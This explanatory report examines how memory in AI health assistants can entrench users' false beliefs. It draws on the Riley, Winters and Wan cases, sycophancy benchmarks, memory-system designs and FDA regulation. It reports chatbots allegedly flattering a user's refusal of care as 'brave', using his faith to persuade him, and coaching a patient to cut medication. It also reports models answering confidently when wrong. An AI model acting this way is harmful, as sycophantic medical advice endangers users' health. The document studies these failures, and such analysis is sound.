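Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, learned in 2024 that he had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer that often progresses slowly. That August, his oncologist, Eddie Marzbani, told him it was time to start treatment. By their next meeting, Riley had become convinced that he had Richter's transformation, a rare change to a more aggressive cancer, and that the treatment would make it worse. Marzbani saw no sign of the transformation in his symptoms, laboratory results or scans, according to The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

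Riley was asking several AI tools about his cancer and especially liked Perplexity, a search engine that writes answers with citations. He sent his oncologist a Perplexity report to support his decision. Riley's son Ben, who writes a newsletter about AI, forwarded the report to two of the researchers it cited. One of them, David Bond, found that it relied on studies only loosely related to the subject, gave percentages that looked made up, and summarised his own work in a way he didn't recognise. Both researchers advised Riley to follow his oncologist's recommendations.

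An angry phone call from Ben only made him more insistent, and he did not change his mind when three doctors agreed that the report was wrong. He began treatment only months later, when his health was failing, and was too frail to continue after a few infusions. He died shortly before Christmas 2025. A Perplexity spokesperson said the company was deeply saddened by his death and committed to improving accuracy.

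The accounts differ on where the belief came from. In *The role of AI in the death of my father*, Ben Riley writes that his father believed it because Perplexity told him so. Manoranjan and colleagues cite the case as an example of sycophancy, in which the AI reinforced what the father already thought. If Perplexity introduced the belief, it first made an ordinary factual error, and sycophancy could only have come later. Without the original conversations, nobody can tell which happened.

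It is also unclear how much the AI changed the outcome. Decades of unexplained illness had left Riley distrustful of medicine and afraid of hospitals. His son thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that Riley would have found other research to justify refusing treatment, and writes, "I don't think AI killed my father." The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1426* describes Perplexity only as "allegedly contributing" to the delay.

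Neither Ben Riley's essay nor the newspaper report mentions a memory feature. Joe Riley used several tools for over a year, and he could have carried the belief from one to another by mentioning it in his questions. The case is evidence that a confident, well-referenced answer can support a mistaken belief despite many attempts to correct it, but it is not evidence that stored memories did so.

### Winters v. OpenAI

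Memory plays a larger part in the case of Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida. He filed a lawsuit in San Francisco on July 22, 2026, as CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reported. The following account is his side of the case, as his lawyers present it in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), and no court has tested it.

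Winters had a long history of bowel and prostate trouble, and felt that doctors had largely dismissed it. In June 2025, a dizzy spell forced him to abandon a sermon. An emergency crew examined him and judged him stable. He then described his symptoms to ChatGPT, which was running on GPT-4o at the time. Winters alleges that it diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover at home in his recliner. When he mentioned that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it allegedly called his choice "incredibly brave".

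On July 13, he nearly died when blood clots blocked vessels in both lungs. His doctors concluded that the clots formed because he had moved so little, and thought that smaller clots might have caused some of his earlier symptoms. One wrote, "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia (self-diagnosed from the internet)." Winters alleges that the next day, ChatGPT was again helping him plan a recovery at home instead of the rehabilitation his doctors had recommended.

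The doctor's note is an example of weak provenance. If Winters is right, he got the diagnosis from a chatbot after weeks of conversation rather than working it out from websites. A later reader of the hospital record would not learn that from the words "self-diagnosed".

Winters's lawyers allege that memory across sessions played a part. They write that the feature was on by default, that he left it on, and that ChatGPT built a profile covering his family, faith, medical history and symptoms. They quote entries recording that he "is navigating complex health challenges" and uses scripture and prayer to sustain hope. They also claim that ChatGPT drew on memories of his earlier Bible study in its medical answers, for example by telling him that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail". They list stored memory among the product's design defects.

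None of the entries they quote contains the dysautonomia diagnosis, so although memory allegedly helped ChatGPT find persuasive language, the quotations do not show it storing the false belief and bringing it back. The diagnosis could have persisted through memory, through the long conversations, or because Winters kept mentioning it. The harm would also have begun differently from Marian's, because the assistant allegedly proposed the misconception and Winters adopted it. If an extraction step had later saved the diagnosis as a fact about him, the model's own guess would have become part of his profile.

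OpenAI has publicly disputed the suit. It said that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, and that explaining people's medical decisions by chatbots alone is too simple, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. Winters wants damages and a halt to OpenAI's health product until independent auditors find it safe. The Next Web calls the case reportedly the first of its kind, but the family in an overdose case, Turner-Scott v. OpenAI, also accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

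A more recent suit concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer who died of a seizure. Her family alleges that ChatGPT coached her to reduce her epilepsy medication. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports that by 2025 she was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with it. When she asked about cutting her antidepressant pills without telling her doctor, it allegedly replied that some doctors tolerate this for patients like her. With that many messages, earlier ones could have shaped later answers through memory, long conversations or both, but the number of messages alone doesn't show which.

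### What it would take to estimate the harm

Cases like these can show that a sequence of events is possible, and they sometimes reveal a danger that researchers had not thought to test for. For example, no benchmark described so far tests whether a model will use someone's faith to make bad medical advice more persuasive. Full logs, when available, also show exactly what the assistant wrote and when.

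But cases can't show how common the harm is. Journalists and lawyers hear about people who were badly hurt, and a complaint includes the messages that help the plaintiff. Someone who went to hospital in time because ChatGPT persuaded them to has no reason to sue. A single case also can't show what would have happened otherwise, as Ben Riley acknowledges in his father's case.

OpenAI could test whether the assistant's memory contributed to the harm by rerunning the questions Winters asked in July 2025 on the same model, with and without his stored memories. If the dangerous advice appeared about equally often in both cases, memory probably did not cause it. The company has retired GPT-4o, so this test would be possible only if it kept both the model and the memories that the system retrieved at the time.

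Estimating how many people memory harms requires data on a whole chain of events. Roughly,

people harmed = N × m × r × c × a × h

N is the number of people who ask health questions in a given period. The other terms are probabilities, each assuming that the previous step has happened: that the user has a stored misconception relevant to the question (m), that the system retrieves it (r), that the misconception makes the answer worse (c), that the user acts on the answer (a), and that this causes harm (h).

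Only N is known with any confidence, at about 300 million a week for ChatGPT. As an illustration, suppose m is 1%, an invented figure, and the system always retrieves the misconception. If c is 4%, close to GPT-5.2's worst rate on the science and medicine questions in MIST, memory would spoil the answers of about 120,000 people a week. If c is 41%, the model's worst rate on the moral questions, the number would be about 1.2 million. Most of these people would ignore the answer or act on it without consequence, so neither number is an estimate of harm.

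Companies could measure most of these terms. To estimate m, clinicians could check a random sample of consenting users' profiles against their medical records. Allergy testing provided a similar check on the penicillin label, whereas Dash and colleagues could only compare memories with chats. Companies could calculate r from retrieval logs, and c by having the assistant answer the same real questions with and without the stored line.

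Measuring the last two terms requires following people after the conversation ends, through surveys or linked health records. Comparing users who have memory on with those who have switched it off would be misleading, because people who switch it off may be more careful in other ways. A company would have to randomly assign volunteers to have memory on or off, then compare what the two groups did about their health.

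Such a study would also have to be very large. If researchers followed 300,000 people for a week and found no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. Among 300 million users, that rate would mean about 3,000 people seriously harmed each week.

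## Tests of ways to store beliefs, self-reports and corrections

A company can change what its assistant's memory keeps without knowing how many people the memory has harmed. Researchers have tried several changes, from a warning in the prompt to records that resemble a medical chart. They tested nearly all of them on simulated users and scored the assistant's answers, so they learned how false beliefs become entrenched in a stored profile but very little about whether real users come to hold those beliefs more firmly.

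### Three changes to one memory system

Bensal and colleagues tried three fixes on Mem0, the system that most consistently made models sycophantic in their MIST benchmark. In the simplest fix, they left the stored memories unchanged and added a caveat to the prompt. They warned GPT-5.2 that the memories might contain opinions or misconceptions and asked it to judge the question as a neutral outsider would.

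Mem0 extracts statements mainly from what the user says, so in another fix the researchers relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's to get their content into memory too. The last fix replaced Mem0's extraction with a prose summary of the conversation, written by GPT-5.2, that kept track of who had said what. The summaries were 15% to 25% of the original length, about as short as extracted memories, so extra text can't explain their results.

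| | Mem0 unchanged | Caveat in the prompt | Assistant's turns included | Summary instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions, sycophancy | 41.0% | 26.5% | 20.3% | 12.8% |
| Moral questions, accuracy | 56.0% | 69.5% | 76.0% | 83.0% |
| Science and medicine, sycophancy | 4.3% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Science and medicine, accuracy | 84.9% | 86.5% | 87.1% | 88.8% |
| Recall of past conversations | 73.6% | 72.6% | 75.2% | 75.7% |

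The last row comes from a separate test of 1,986 multiple-choice questions about ten long dialogues. This test checks whether a fix reduces sycophancy only by making the assistant forgetful.

Summaries removed about two-thirds of the sycophancy on both sets of questions. On science and medicine, the rate fell to about what it was when GPT-5.2 reread the full conversation, but on moral questions it was still about twice the full-conversation rate. In the earlier smoking example, the summary preserved both sides of the disagreement, and the model kept the right answer.

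The caveat lowered recall by one point, a small loss over three runs, probably because of its wording. In the recall test, the researchers instructed the model not to base its answer on any "opinions, preferences, or stated beliefs" in the memories, and some of the questions presumably ask about those things. A health assistant with this instruction might rightly distrust Marian's theory about her statin but also disregard her wish to avoid tablets.

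Relabelling the assistant's messages also led Mem0 to attribute the assistant's opinion to the user in one MIST dilemma. The user thinks John should break up with Lisa by text message, and the assistant argues for doing it in person. Mem0 stored that the user prefers a text "but also believes breakups should be in person". In Marian's conversation, the same relabelling might produce "User believes her statin causes memory loss, but also believes poor sleep is the likelier cause." Marian never said she believed the second part, but an assistant that retrieved this memory could conclude that it had partly persuaded her.

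GPT-5.2 still answered more accurately with these muddled memories. Bensal and colleagues infer that getting the correction into memory helps even when it is attributed to the wrong person. That may be enough for an exam question, but an assistant needs a record of which side the user was on to continue a disagreement with her. Bensal and colleagues describe the relabelling as a probe, not something to deploy. They recommend an extraction step that keeps both views and attributes each correctly, but they did not test one.

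Their method cannot revise an old summary when the user says something new, so after a year Marian could have a dozen summaries that contradict one another. MIST would not reveal this weakness, because each of its questions follows a single earlier conversation.

Bensal and colleagues also looked for a way to filter out dangerous memories. They trained small classifiers to predict which correct answers a model would abandon, using the question, the memories or both. Most did little better than chance. The benchmark is small for training a classifier, so a larger effort might succeed. But if a filter's only input is "User's statin causes memory loss", nothing in that input shows that the claim was a guess.

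### PIA: a memory built like a chart

A system can avoid that problem by saving the evidence along with the statement. *PIA* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that the South Korean internet company Naver runs for a consumer health agent. It sorts what users say into 23 types of record, such as an allergy, a condition diagnosed by a doctor, a symptom, a night's sleep or a single dose of medicine. Each type has its own fields, and each record includes an exact quotation from the user.

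In PIA, the language model copies a phrase such as "three days ago" without interpreting it, and ordinary software calculates the date. PIA stores when something happened separately from when the user mentioned it. If the user gave no date for the event, PIA leaves the event date empty.

PIA also saves a test result only if the test's name exactly matches an entry in a medical dictionary, which covers 319 tests under 4,494 names. Names that nearly match go into a queue for the people who maintain the dictionary. When the agent requests a test that the user has never reported, PIA returns nothing rather than the most similar test, which would be the wrong one.

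So far, this strictness applies only to test results, with medicines to follow. For conversation in general, PIA's model is instructed to keep a remark when in doubt, because a missed fact is lost for good, so it would probably store Marian's remark. Her forgetfulness would fit the symptom type and her statin the prescription type, but there is no type for beliefs about causes. Her theory would presumably go into a catch-all category, "conversation event". The quotation would still preserve her "I think" and her "maybe".

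PIA would be less likely to keep the assistant's correction. Its instructions forbid recording any value, drug or event that only the assistant has mentioned, unless the user asserts or adopts it. This sensibly guards against a model's guess entering a profile unnoticed, as could have happened with the diagnosis in the Winters complaint. But if the user accepts the guess, PIA treats it as the user's own report, which hides that it came from the model. PIA also has no record type for corrections.

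Users can correct or delete their records, and PIA then regenerates its written description of the user, so a deleted error should not survive there. But PIA keeps each conversation twice, once as typed records and once in a looser store of facts and links between them. Yoon and colleagues say that deletions apply to the records but don't say whether they also apply to the second store. An earlier version of PIA rejected any claim in the description that it could not trace to a record. The developers dropped this check after finding that the wording of the queries to memory affected quality more. The description still lists the memories it is based on, but this protects against false claims less than the check did.

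In tests with 20 invented users, PIA never kept a remark that it should have ignored, and it missed 11% of those it should have kept. Yoon and colleagues did not compare it with other memory systems, and privacy rules prevent them from publishing results on real users. PIA is good evidence that a company can run this kind of memory in a product, but it is unknown whether PIA makes answers less sycophantic.

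Yoon and colleagues found that 8 of the 9 nights of sleep reported in a pilot were bad, and they conclude that people mention sleep when it goes wrong. The number can't support this, because they also state that all the users in the paper are synthetic, so it only reflects how a person or a model wrote the test data. The conclusion is still plausible, since few people open a health app to report that they slept well. PIA now records how many days a series of reports covers and treats the other days as missing. The same precaution would help with Marian, who might mention her memory on five bad days in six months. Averaging those reports would make her memory look bad throughout.

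### Learning how far to trust each source

Recording where information came from is useful only if the assistant gives each source the right weight. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, 2026) simulated 480 people for 30 days, with five sources of information about each person: a long-term profile, a planner, daily self-reports, an activity log and a device. The sources covered work, diet, sleep, exercise and social life, and each had its own kind of error. For example, planners included exercise that never happened, self-reports overstated sleep and understated working hours, and device records had gaps. The test questions each had three or four possible answers.

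The most accurate method learned each source's errors from simulated people whose true behaviour it could see. In its simplest form, the calculation is

P(v | r₁, …, r₅) ∝ P(v) × P(r₁ | v) × … × P(r₅ | v)

Here v is a possible true answer and r₁ to r₅ are what the five sources report. If a planner shows five gym sessions a week whether the person goes five times or never, P(r | v) is about the same for every v, so the planner barely affects the result. This is the reasoning used earlier to weigh a user's report of diabetes, extended to several sources.

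| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learns each source's errors | 80.3% |
| Uses the best single source for each question | 77.3% |
| Best prompted language model | 70.0% |
| Takes a majority vote of the sources | about 69% |

Majority voting did badly because several biased sources can outvote an accurate one. The best prompted model already had a description of each source's bias, but such descriptions raised models' accuracy by only 0.8 to 5.9 points. GPT-5.4 scored 71.4% when it received the same extracted values as the trained method, so reading the sources was not the main difficulty. These findings fit the MIST result for the caveat, in that a warning about a source helps somewhat but does not specify how wary the model should be.

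Yang and colleagues also let the methods decline to answer. The trained method then answered 78.3% of the questions and got 85.3% of those right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 67 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 22 refusals, compared with 80 right and 20 wrong when it had to answer everything. Allowing refusals therefore meant 13 or 14 fewer right answers and about 8 fewer wrong ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Wrong answers about medicines often do that much harm, but wrong dinner suggestions rarely do.

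Language models seldom used the option not to answer. The best of them still answered 95.4% of the questions, with an accuracy of 71.0%. Wang and colleagues found the same fault in medical memory systems using MedMemoryBench, the simulated year of consultations described earlier. When the systems were wrong, they gave a confident answer instead of indicating that they lacked the answer in 60% to 92% of cases, depending on the system. A health assistant can also ask the user or suggest that a clinician check, which is better than staying silent.

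The simulated distortions were tidier than real ones, and the method needs data from people whose true behaviour is known. A company could get such data for some health facts by comparing self-reports with records and tests. The studies in which patients reliably reported diabetes but rarely reported kidney disease are a start. For theories about causes, hardly anyone knows the true answer, so the method would have little data to learn from. The formula also assumes that sources err independently, so it would count copies of one remark several times unless the software linked them to the original.

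### Misreported values, crowded memories and outdated ones

A user can also contradict herself by mistake. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management*, tested this with HealthJev, an assistant that sorts memories into a personal profile, reusable procedures and traces of single conversations. They took the hospital records of 20 real patients, with identifying details removed, and had a language model play each patient for 90 days. Among other things, the assistant had to correct values the patient misreported. It had only the patient's messages to work from, so it had to detect the conflict with an earlier message. Another 180 tasks checked whether it used the latest value, such as the current dose on day 45 after a change on day 12.

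HealthJev scored 0.668 out of 1 overall, compared with 0.634 for the best rival. An automated judge gave each day a single score covering everything from recall to privacy, so these figures don't show how often HealthJev corrected a misreported value. A misreported value is also the easiest kind of error to correct, because the right value exists somewhere, whereas Marian's theory has no earlier entry to check it against.

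An earlier version of the paper, about a predecessor called HealthClaw, describes a failure in a test of screening for fatty liver disease. The underlying model already tended towards that diagnosis, and weak evidence from memory and other tools strengthened the tendency. Li and colleagues suggest that future systems should require explicit counter-evidence before a recurring memory can strengthen a conclusion. This would also guard against double counting, but they have not reported a test of it.

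Storing too many memories can lower an assistant's accuracy, even when the memories are correct. Wang and colleagues added about 200 sessions to the roughly 100 consultations of each MedMemoryBench patient. The added sessions contained general health questions and questions asked for relatives with their own illnesses and medicines. Average accuracy fell by 1 to 16 points for all 13 methods tested. Mem0 dropped from 39.2% to 35.8% and A-Mem from 44.8% to 29.3%. Wang and colleagues call this *memory saturation*. As similar entries accumulate, the system retrieves redundant or outdated ones, and the noise can also make it worse at choosing what to save.

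The results combine the two kinds of added session, so it is unknown how much of the damage came from relatives' details. Adding a field that records whom each statement is about would be a simple precaution. Letta, the best memory system in both conditions, keeps a block of key facts in the model's context for every question. That is a good place for a penicillin allergy confirmed by a test, but a disputed belief stored there would also be in the context for every answer.

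Memories also go out of date. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, built a benchmark called Memora in which ten simulated users change their preferences, activities and goals over a week, a month or a quarter. Most memory tests reward an answer for containing the right facts and ignore any obsolete ones beside them. Memora deducts points for these:

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F)), where λ = n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

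For a question with n₁ current facts and n₂ outdated ones, P is the share of the current facts that the answer includes, and F is the share of the outdated facts that it leaves out. Suppose a user who takes three medicines and has stopped a fourth asks for a list of her medicines. An answer that names all four has P = 1, F = 0 and λ = 1/4, so it scores 0.75, whereas an ordinary recall test would give it full marks.

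Across six memory systems, the average deduction grew from 18.2 points over the simulated week to 29.5 over the quarter, out of a possible 300. Recall also got worse, so the deduction rose from about an eighth of the points for recall to more than a quarter. Uddin and colleagues also read 25 faulty recommendations by the best system for that task and traced 16 to outdated memories. In one, the system suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction.

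Memora has no health questions, and all six systems used GPT-4o mini, an old model, though newer models that read as much of the history as they could fit also reused outdated facts. The simulated users also announced their changes of mind, whereas someone who stops blaming her statin without saying so gives the assistant no new information to update its memory with.

### What an entry for a disputed belief could contain

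No published system combines these pieces for beliefs about health. The following entry for Marian is an untested proposal. It assumes that she answered the correction in March with "OK, thanks."

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| About | Marian herself |
| Type | Theory about the cause of a symptom |
| Status | Disputed |
| Her words | "I think my statin is causing my memory loss, or maybe it's that I've slept badly since my shifts changed." |
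| Source | Marian, in conversation; no clinician has assessed it |
| Date mentioned | March 3, 2026 |
| Dates of events | Statin started in January 2026; start of forgetfulness and date of shift change unknown |
| Linked records | Symptom: forgetfulness. Prescription: statin |
| Correction given | March 3: timing alone doesn't point to the statin; poor sleep is likelier; see the doctor before stopping |
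| Her response | "OK, thanks." Not known whether she agreed |
| Raise again if | She is deciding whether to take the statin, is preparing to see a doctor, or reports a new symptom or result |
| Otherwise | Keep out of the prompt |
| Delete | March 3, 2027, unless she brings it up again |

The type has to control what the software does. In MIST, models often followed a stored claim even when Mem0 had labelled it as the user's belief, so putting the word "disputed" in a prompt would probably not stop them. Software can use the type to keep the entry out of the prompt unless one of the conditions applies, keep it off the list of active medical conditions, and link later mentions to it instead of saving each as a new entry.

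Her forgetfulness has its own record because it may be real even if the statin isn't causing it. That record should stay if her doctor rules out the statin. The correction includes the alternative explanation so that the assistant can offer it again. Her reply is quoted rather than summarized as "now understands" because no one knows whether she does.

An entry's status can change without erasing its history. PIA already does this for goals, which it can mark as achieved, abandoned or superseded, so a switch from losing weight to maintaining it doesn't look like a contradiction. Marian's theory could move from disputed to confirmed if she and her doctor tested it and found it was right, or to dropped if she said she no longer believed it. The dropped entry would stay in the record, like the placeholder some hospitals leave after a negative penicillin test, so the assistant could see that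 the idea isn't new if she mentioned it again.

An entry like this is many times longer than "User's statin causes memory loss", and a model has to fill in every field correctly. A made-up response from Marian would be worse than an empty field. Requiring an exact quotation, as PIA does, would let software check at least that part.

### When to raise a corrected belief again

Because corrections fade, the best time to repeat one is shortly before the user acts on the belief. But bringing the belief up can make it more familiar or feed health anxiety, and the user may have dropped it long ago. A rough way to weigh the benefit against these costs is to raise the belief when

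b × d × w × L > k

where b is the chance that she still holds it, d is the chance that it would lead her to a harmful choice, w is the chance that discussing it now would prevent that choice, L is the harm the choice would do, and k is the cost of bringing it up, in irritation or renewed worry. Suppose Marian is deciding whether to renew her prescription, with b at 60% and d and w at 30% each. These numbers are invented. Their product is 5.4%, so raising the subject is worthwhile if wrongly stopping the statin would be more than about 19 times as bad as an unwelcome reminder. For somebody at real risk of a heart attack, it surely is. If she asks for a crossword clue, d is practically zero, and the assistant should say nothing about statins or memory.

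But when there is new evidence, the assistant should reopen the question to find out whether it was wrong, even if persuading her would achieve little.

| What Marian does | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Asks whether she can take the statin every other day | Answer, then ask what prompted the question; discuss the theory if she brings it up |
| Asks which medicines to mention at a check-up | Raise her suspicion as an open question for the doctor, together with her sleep |
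| Says she stopped the statin and her memory improved | Record this as a new observation, reconsider the correction, and suggest she tell her doctor soon |
| Says she got lost driving home | Treat it as a new symptom that needs a doctor, and don't reuse the explanation from March |
| Asks for the ninth time in two weeks whether forgetting names means dementia | Acknowledge the pattern and suggest talking to her doctor about the worry, without repeating the whole correction |
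| Asks for help with a crossword or a recipe | Leave it alone |

In most of these cases, the assistant should ask what she thinks now before correcting anything, as clinicians do. For the check-up in September, it could list her medicines, add that in March she had wondered whether the statin was affecting her memory, and ask whether this still bothers her. If so, she should mention it to the doctor along with her shifts and her sleep. The doctor would then hear about a symptom with two possible causes rather than an established side effect.

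The weakest part of this rule is its timing, because no study has tested when an assistant should return to a user's theory. The probabilities in the formula are also hard to estimate for one person. A company could start by having the assistant revisit corrected beliefs that affect a short list of high-stakes decisions, such as stopping a prescribed medicine, refusing a treatment or delaying urgent care, and leave other corrected beliefs alone unless the user mentions them.

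### The case for forgetting beliefs

A simpler design would not store such beliefs. The assistant would remember Marian's statin, forgetfulness, allergy and dislike of tablets, but not her theory. Bensal and colleagues suggest that users would be better off in some situations if developers left out memory systems altogether.

The evidence for not saving users' theories about their health is fairly strong. Even the best fix tested left sycophancy on moral questions at 12.8%, compared with 1% when GPT-5.2 had no history. A theory that the assistant never saves can't become outdated, displace better information or end up on a list of the user's conditions. Users can repeat a belief when it matters to them, and what they say then will be more current than an older note. No trial has shown that remembering a user's misconceptions helps an assistant correct them.

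Keeping more of a user's history also reduces privacy. In the tests of HealthClaw, a model with the full history answered 61.2% of questions about the user's past correctly, compared with 45.7% for HealthClaw's selective memory. But the model with the full history broke a constraint in 53% of the privacy tests, compared with 24% for HealthClaw.

Forgetting a user's theory can also cause problems. The assistant would lose its correction along with the theory, and may respond to the same belief differently next time, perhaps by agreeing with it. It would also miss the possible reason behind a question about taking the statin every other day. Some theories are right, and a patient who has spent a year working out what triggers her migraines would not want an assistant to forget her conclusions every week. Storing only her observations would help, but people rarely separate what they noticed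 from what they think it means, so the extraction step would have to do it for them.

Whether an assistant stores users' theories about causes should depend on what its memory system can preserve. An assistant that stores one-line facts should leave these theories out, because it will keep the claim but lose the doubt and the correction. One that can keep the whole entry, including any doubt and correction, and use it only when a decision depends on it can reasonably store them. A direct test would give the same model three kinds of memory (no theories, one-line theories and full entries) and ask it the same health questions, some from users whose theories are wrong and some from users whose theories are right. None of the benchmarks described here makes that comparison.

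## How regulators treat health software that builds up a profile of its user

Suppose Marian stops taking her statin, without seeing her doctor, because the assistant told her in September that it affects her memory. Companies that offer health assistants face many rules on what data they may keep about her, whether she can correct it, and what they may promise. Rules on the quality of advice, chiefly medical device law, govern whether a company must show that its product is safe and works before selling it. Device law deals most directly with bad advice, but it applies only if a product has a medical purpose, which depends largely on how the company describes it.

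### When software is a medical device in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, prevent or mitigate a disease. The maker may then need the FDA's permission to sell it, and has to follow manufacturing rules and report serious injuries. OpenAI says Health in ChatGPT supports medical care and "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". That statement is evidence that the product isn't a device, but it isn't conclusive, because FDA regulations also let the agency infer a product's intended use from its design and how the company sells it.

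In 2016 Congress excluded software for maintaining a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a device, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA's guidance *General Wellness* (2026), revised on January 6, goes further by stating that the agency does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products, even those that might technically be devices. A company can offer to improve sleep or fitness, or claim that healthy habits "may help living well with" a condition such as type 2 diabetes. The new version also lets wearables estimate blood pressure for wellness purposes if the maker has validated the values.

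This policy easily covers an assistant that remembers Marian's early shifts and suggests a bedtime, but not one that attributes her symptom to a prescribed drug, because that answer bears on her treatment. The FDA regulates software function by function, so a product may be partly a device and partly not. That distinction is hard to apply when she can get both answers in the same chat.

The guidance's test for low risk also fits advice poorly, because it concerns physical hazards such as needles, implants, lasers and radiation. In one example, the FDA acknowledges that an exercise tracker may be inaccurate but still considers it low risk because it makes no claims about disease. That is reasonable for a step counter, but the test offers little protection if an assistant stores a falsehood that is harmless in a chat about exercise and then uses it in a chat about medicines, where it is dangerous.

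### Why the decision-support exemption stops at the patient

Congress also exempted some software that helps with medical decisions. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a function has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
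3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Marian is not a health care professional, so an assistant that advises her fails the third condition however good its advice is. The FDA gives the example of an app that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes. The app is a device partly because a patient uses it. The fourth condition explains the reasoning behind the third. A doctor can compare a recommendation with the guideline and the patient's chart, and overrule it. Marian would find this harder, and the recommendation she gets is based on her own guess from March, which she already believes.

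The January revision widened the gap between the two kinds of user. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a doctor a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, provided the software meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency could have reinterpreted the exemption instead. Choosing not to enforce the rules leaves the agency free to change its policy later.

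For doctors' software, the guidance also recommends identifying the medical information used to make a recommendation and flagging missing or unexpected values. This is the closest the FDA comes to asking for a record of where information came from. With software that does this, a doctor might notice that "statin-induced memory loss" did not come from a clinician. This guidance doesn't give the same protection to Marian, who has less training to spot the problem.

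The FDA will not necessarily act on software that fails to qualify for the exemption. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) page, older policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers, and under these the agency leaves many lower-risk functions alone. Some answers from consumer health assistants look like device functions, but nobody has said publicly which ones the FDA will treat that way.

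### What the FDA's advisers said, and what the agency is considering

On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice is not binding, discussed generative AI for mental health. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the FDA's briefing for the meeting, reports that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for mental health. Most mental health apps are released as wellness products that the FDA has not reviewed, and users may not know the difference.

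According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the agency asked the committee about a hypothetical prescription device that gives therapy to a patient with major depression. Mondaq's *The AI Chatbot Is In* reports that members raised the risks of bias, invented information and sycophancy, and worried that nobody would catch the device's errors or notice cues it had missed if no professional was involved. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee* reports that experts at the meeting also wanted a clearer line between devices and wellness products, and separate treatment for products sold directly to consumers. The concern about sycophancy fits Marian's case well, but the meeting was about products meant to diagnose or treat psychiatric illness, which the FDA already expects to oversee.

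The FDA took up the wider question on August 18, 2026, in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency stresses on its web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The paper outlines a way to rate each function by how far it directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Among the agency's examples, as reported in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although both only provide information.

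Several of the FDA's ideas would affect assistants with memory. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that a more personalised answer may count as more directive, even if it avoids words like "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is also considering whether patients face greater risks than professionals because they are less able to judge an answer, and how to treat conversations that begin with general information and gradually turn into instructions. A stored belief can produce the same shift over months without a reviewer being able to see it in any single conversation.

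The most important question is which generative functions count as medical devices. The FDA's discussion paper does not explain this, and formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency had received hundreds of comments by the time the comment period closed on October 19, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

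It is unclear how many generative AI products the FDA already regulates. MedTech Dive wrote in September that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, so the disagreement may only be about what counts as generative AI. Either way, UpDoc is far narrower than an assistant that discusses any symptom with anyone.

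### Do plans for approved changes cover a growing memory?

A maker normally has to go back to the FDA before making a significant change to an authorised device. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The first such plans date from 2020, according to Covington, several years before Congress formally authorised them.

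These plans suit a company that intends to retrain a model on new scans. They may also cover changes that differ from one hospital or patient to another. But Marian's assistant gives a different answer in September than it did in March, although the company has not changed the model, the extraction step or the retrieval software. Only the text about her is new. On the most natural reading, her profile is an input to the device, like a blood pressure reading, and a new memory is not a modification that needs a plan.

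A new memory could arguably count as a modification, since the discussion paper counts changes to prompts and retrieval strategies among the ways a generative device can evolve, and a retrieved memory becomes part of the prompt. However, treating each new memory as a modification would be unworkable, because no company could list in advance everything its users might say. Hall Render sees a similar difficulty even with ordinary updates to generative AI, which makers can rarely specify fully beforehand.

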